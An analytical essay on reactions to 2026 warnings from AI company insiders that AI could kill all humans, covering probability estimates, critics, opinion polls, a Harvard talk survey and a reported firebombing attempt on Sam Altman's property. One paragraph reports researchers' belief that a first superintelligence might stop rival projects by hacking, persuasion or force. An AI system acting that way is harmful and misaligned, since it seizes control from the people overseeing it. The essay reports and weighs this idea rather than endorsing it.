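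### A safety officer's measurement

Most other people's reactions did depend on what kind of claim they took the 10 percent to be. Hubinger's job title makes it easy to treat the figure as a professional finding. Axios compared such warnings to one from Boeing's head of safety, though a real head of safety who believed such a figure would ground the aircraft. It reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear "a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment".

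Gold tries to correct this impression by questioning the speakers' credentials. He points out that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and Coxon had three years in the field, and says neither has broad experience of government, biology or how complex systems fail. This is a fair reason not to treat them as authorities on everything an extinction would involve. But Hinton has worked on AI for decades and gives a similar figure, so inexperience does not explain the estimate.

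News reports also made Hubinger's estimate seem more ordinary than it is. Many people share his worry, but few put the risk so high. Nolan calls the estimate close to the 10 percent that researchers gave in the 2022 survey when asked about losing control of AI. But that question had no deadline and included severe disempowerment as well as extinction, while Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave only a 5 percent chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is a smaller disaster with a later deadline. Axios says that influential figures have echoed Hubinger's position for years, but the estimates it cites from Hinton, Musk and Amodei have no ten-year limit.

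### An admission of ignorance

Other readers thought the number showed only that nobody knows. Shendruk calls P(doom) a hunch and adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Those failures prove little, because if any of the predictions had been correct, nobody would be alive now to consider the record.

Lambert calls estimating annihilation "useless", but he makes an estimate himself in the same essay when he writes that the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. He needs that estimate to justify giving more attention to cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also credits Hubinger with saying exactly what he meant, the death of all humans, when many people leave "existential risk" undefined.

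Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) told readers that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". It also said that ignoring them would be reckless, since insiders see models before the public does and dozens of them had sounded increasingly frightened for months. These positions are compatible, because insiders' fear is a good reason to investigate even though outsiders can't tell from it alone whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent.

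### A communications blunder

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill responded on 13 September with an essay that, by Gold's summary, calls it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way. Gold agrees, and wants researchers to warn people and explain how things could go wrong, but without giving a number that has no data behind it.

Critics faulted Coxon for leaving out details, not for giving unsupported numbers. Fortune (2026) objected that he named no leaders who should resign and proposed no legislation. It quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and said he offered no proof of specific negligence that someone could correct. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job", though Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about four months and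 at OpenAI before that.

Coxon partly answered Lorenz in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that the race would force it to cut corners. His claim that neither company was acting responsibly sounds like an accusation about past conduct, but the interview supports only the weaker claim that the race itself is irresponsible.

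Hubinger's post was awful publicity for a company preparing to sell shares, but as a statement of belief it was better than most. It didn't say what conditions the estimate assumed or how firm it was. Adding both would have taken only a sentence or two and might have prevented some of the confusion. If Hubinger holds this belief, keeping quiet would have widened the gap between private fear and public calm that Coxon was complaining about.

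Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere but that the episode was "very bad for the AI ecosystem" because it pushed opinion towards the extremes. He expects that some enthusiasts for fast progress will now dismiss every safety measure as the product of mass delusion, and that people who worry about cyberattacks but not extinction will find it harder to be heard.

### Marketing

Many people suspected that the warnings were advertising, because calling a product powerful enough to end the world makes it sound valuable. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Critics also argued that alarm would lead to regulation that suited the largest companies.

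Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, because he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He did keep his OpenAI shares, but accusing that company of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise their price. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it isn't evidence about Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic.

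A better reason to doubt the marketing theory in their case is that safety researchers had been giving similar warnings for years before the listing. A senior employee who says there is no plan to control the product is also unlikely to reassure investors.

Suspicious readers can still ask why anyone would build something they believed might kill everyone. Marks blames commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will get there first. The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes a stranger motive. He says many AI researchers think the first true superintelligence would stop all rival projects by hacking, persuasion or even force. Someone who believes this and thinks they could build a safe one has more reason to work fast the more frightened they are. Building AI is therefore consistent with sincerely believing it is dangerous, but that sincerity isn't evidence that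 the belief is correct. Lambert thinks people at these companies, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement.

### What the polls found

Before Coxon resigned, most Americans surveyed already thought AI might destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. In it, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

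Politico polled Americans during the September argument. According to *Anket*, a report by Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, 17 percent called the risk that AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called it "seriously high" and about a third called it "moderate". Some of the 17 percent may have been nearly sure that AI will destroy humanity, which few experts believe, while others may only have been sure that the risk exists.

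Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The questions differ, so the 20-point difference from October's 53 percent doesn't show that the posts frightened more people. Someone who gave extinction a 10 percent chance might tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned, but should not tell YouGov that extinction was likely.

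A fairer comparison comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which sets its 2026 results beside those from 2023:

| Concerned that AI could end humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The two sets of results are three years apart, so one week in September can't explain the rise among liberals. The worry used to be about equally common in the two groups, and the growing gap matters for anyone who hopes to turn concern into law. The gap may be smaller between voters for the two parties. Anadolu Ajansı reports that 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump voters called the risk moderate, which presumably means moderate or higher, since only a third of all respondents chose "moderate" itself.

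Support for action fell as the proposed action became more drastic. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In Politico's poll, 48 percent thought AI was already good enough and that developers should suspend work on it to reduce the risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People who take a risk seriously without being sure of it would probably answer this way, approving minor precautions more readily than drastic ones.

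### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Shendruk also complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from what AI is already doing. She cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a self-driving car that hit a child and scammers who used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. She suspects that AI companies benefit from the distraction.

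The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, whichever headlines they saw.

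Quinnipiac's results support the same conclusion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans.

These findings are evidence against the claim that ordinary people can worry about only one thing at a time. They do not show how editors and legislators divide their time, which is more limited than concern. For example, a senator who spends an afternoon at a briefing on superintelligence can't spend it on fraud. Reading a few headlines in an experiment also only weakly reproduces the effect of a week of constant coverage.

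### An hour with a pessimist

The survey at Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026 was a small test of how a near-certain message affects an audience. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares compared the answers of the 89 people who completed the survey before and after the event.

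The audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89, 29 people gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change. The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change, in percentage points |
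|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The change in the expert row comes from only two people who lowered their answers, so it may be chance. The newcomers also became more sure of their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. It could also be a sign of overconfidence, since an hour with one persuasive speaker gives a newcomer little reason to feel much surer about a question that divides specialists.

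Even so, the talk did not make the typical listener nearly certain. The mean moved about a seventh of the way from its starting value to 95 percent.

The study has serious limits, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People chose to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and most were already worried. Half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in a second form. Some respondents may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. The averages are rough because the answer bands were wide, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk.

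Everyone heard the same message, so the results can't show whether a speaker who put the risk at 10 percent would have persuaded more or fewer people. To find out, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups texts that differ only in the stated probability, then ask what people believed, how they felt and what they were willing to do.

### Despair and violence

Persuading people that doom is nearly certain could do harm by making them give up. The available evidence suggests that most people don't react so strongly. SmarterArticles points out that in the October 2025 survey, where 53 percent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People say that humanity may not survive AI and still use it for everyday tasks. That might show resilience, or that many of them don't fully believe what they tell pollsters.

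At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. People who had lost all hope would have little reason to want that. But the survey did not measure distress, and it did not follow up with people after the event.

Violence is much rarer than despair and much harder to study. In spring 2026 someone attacked a property with a Molotov cocktail in an attempt to kill Sam Altman, according to *On AI Doom*, a blog post from the following month. The firebomb reached only a driveway gate. According to the post, the suspect carried a letter stating his intentions and other documents arguing that AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. He had reportedly published an essay on the subject a couple of months earlier.

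The same blog post says that the suspect's beliefs were not far from those of leading figures in the field, and cites estimates of 20 to 50 percent from Musk, Amodei and Hinton. These figures are frightening but far from near-certainty, so someone who hears them as "we are all going to die" has misunderstood them. The post also quotes Altman himself as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably lead to the end of the world".

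One attack can't show that pessimistic messages cause violence. The suspect might have turned violent over some other cause if he had never heard of AI, and nobody knows which warnings, if any, affected him. Believing that AI will probably destroy humanity is plainly not enough by itself to make someone violent. The polls imply that by October 2025 more than 100 million American adults thought this outcome at least somewhat likely, but almost none of them attacked anyone.

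That does not prove the messages harmless. A style of speaking could double the chance that a listener would commit an attack, from one in 100 million to one in 50 million, and no survey could detect the change. Claims that catastrophe is nearly certain might carry more of this risk than moderate estimates, because a person who thinks that everyone is about to die may feel that he has nothing to lose. Violence still would not help, because OpenAI and its rivals would carry on without any one executive. People who believe that catastrophe is nearly certain can say openly that violence would not help, and can tell frightened listeners what they could usefully do instead.
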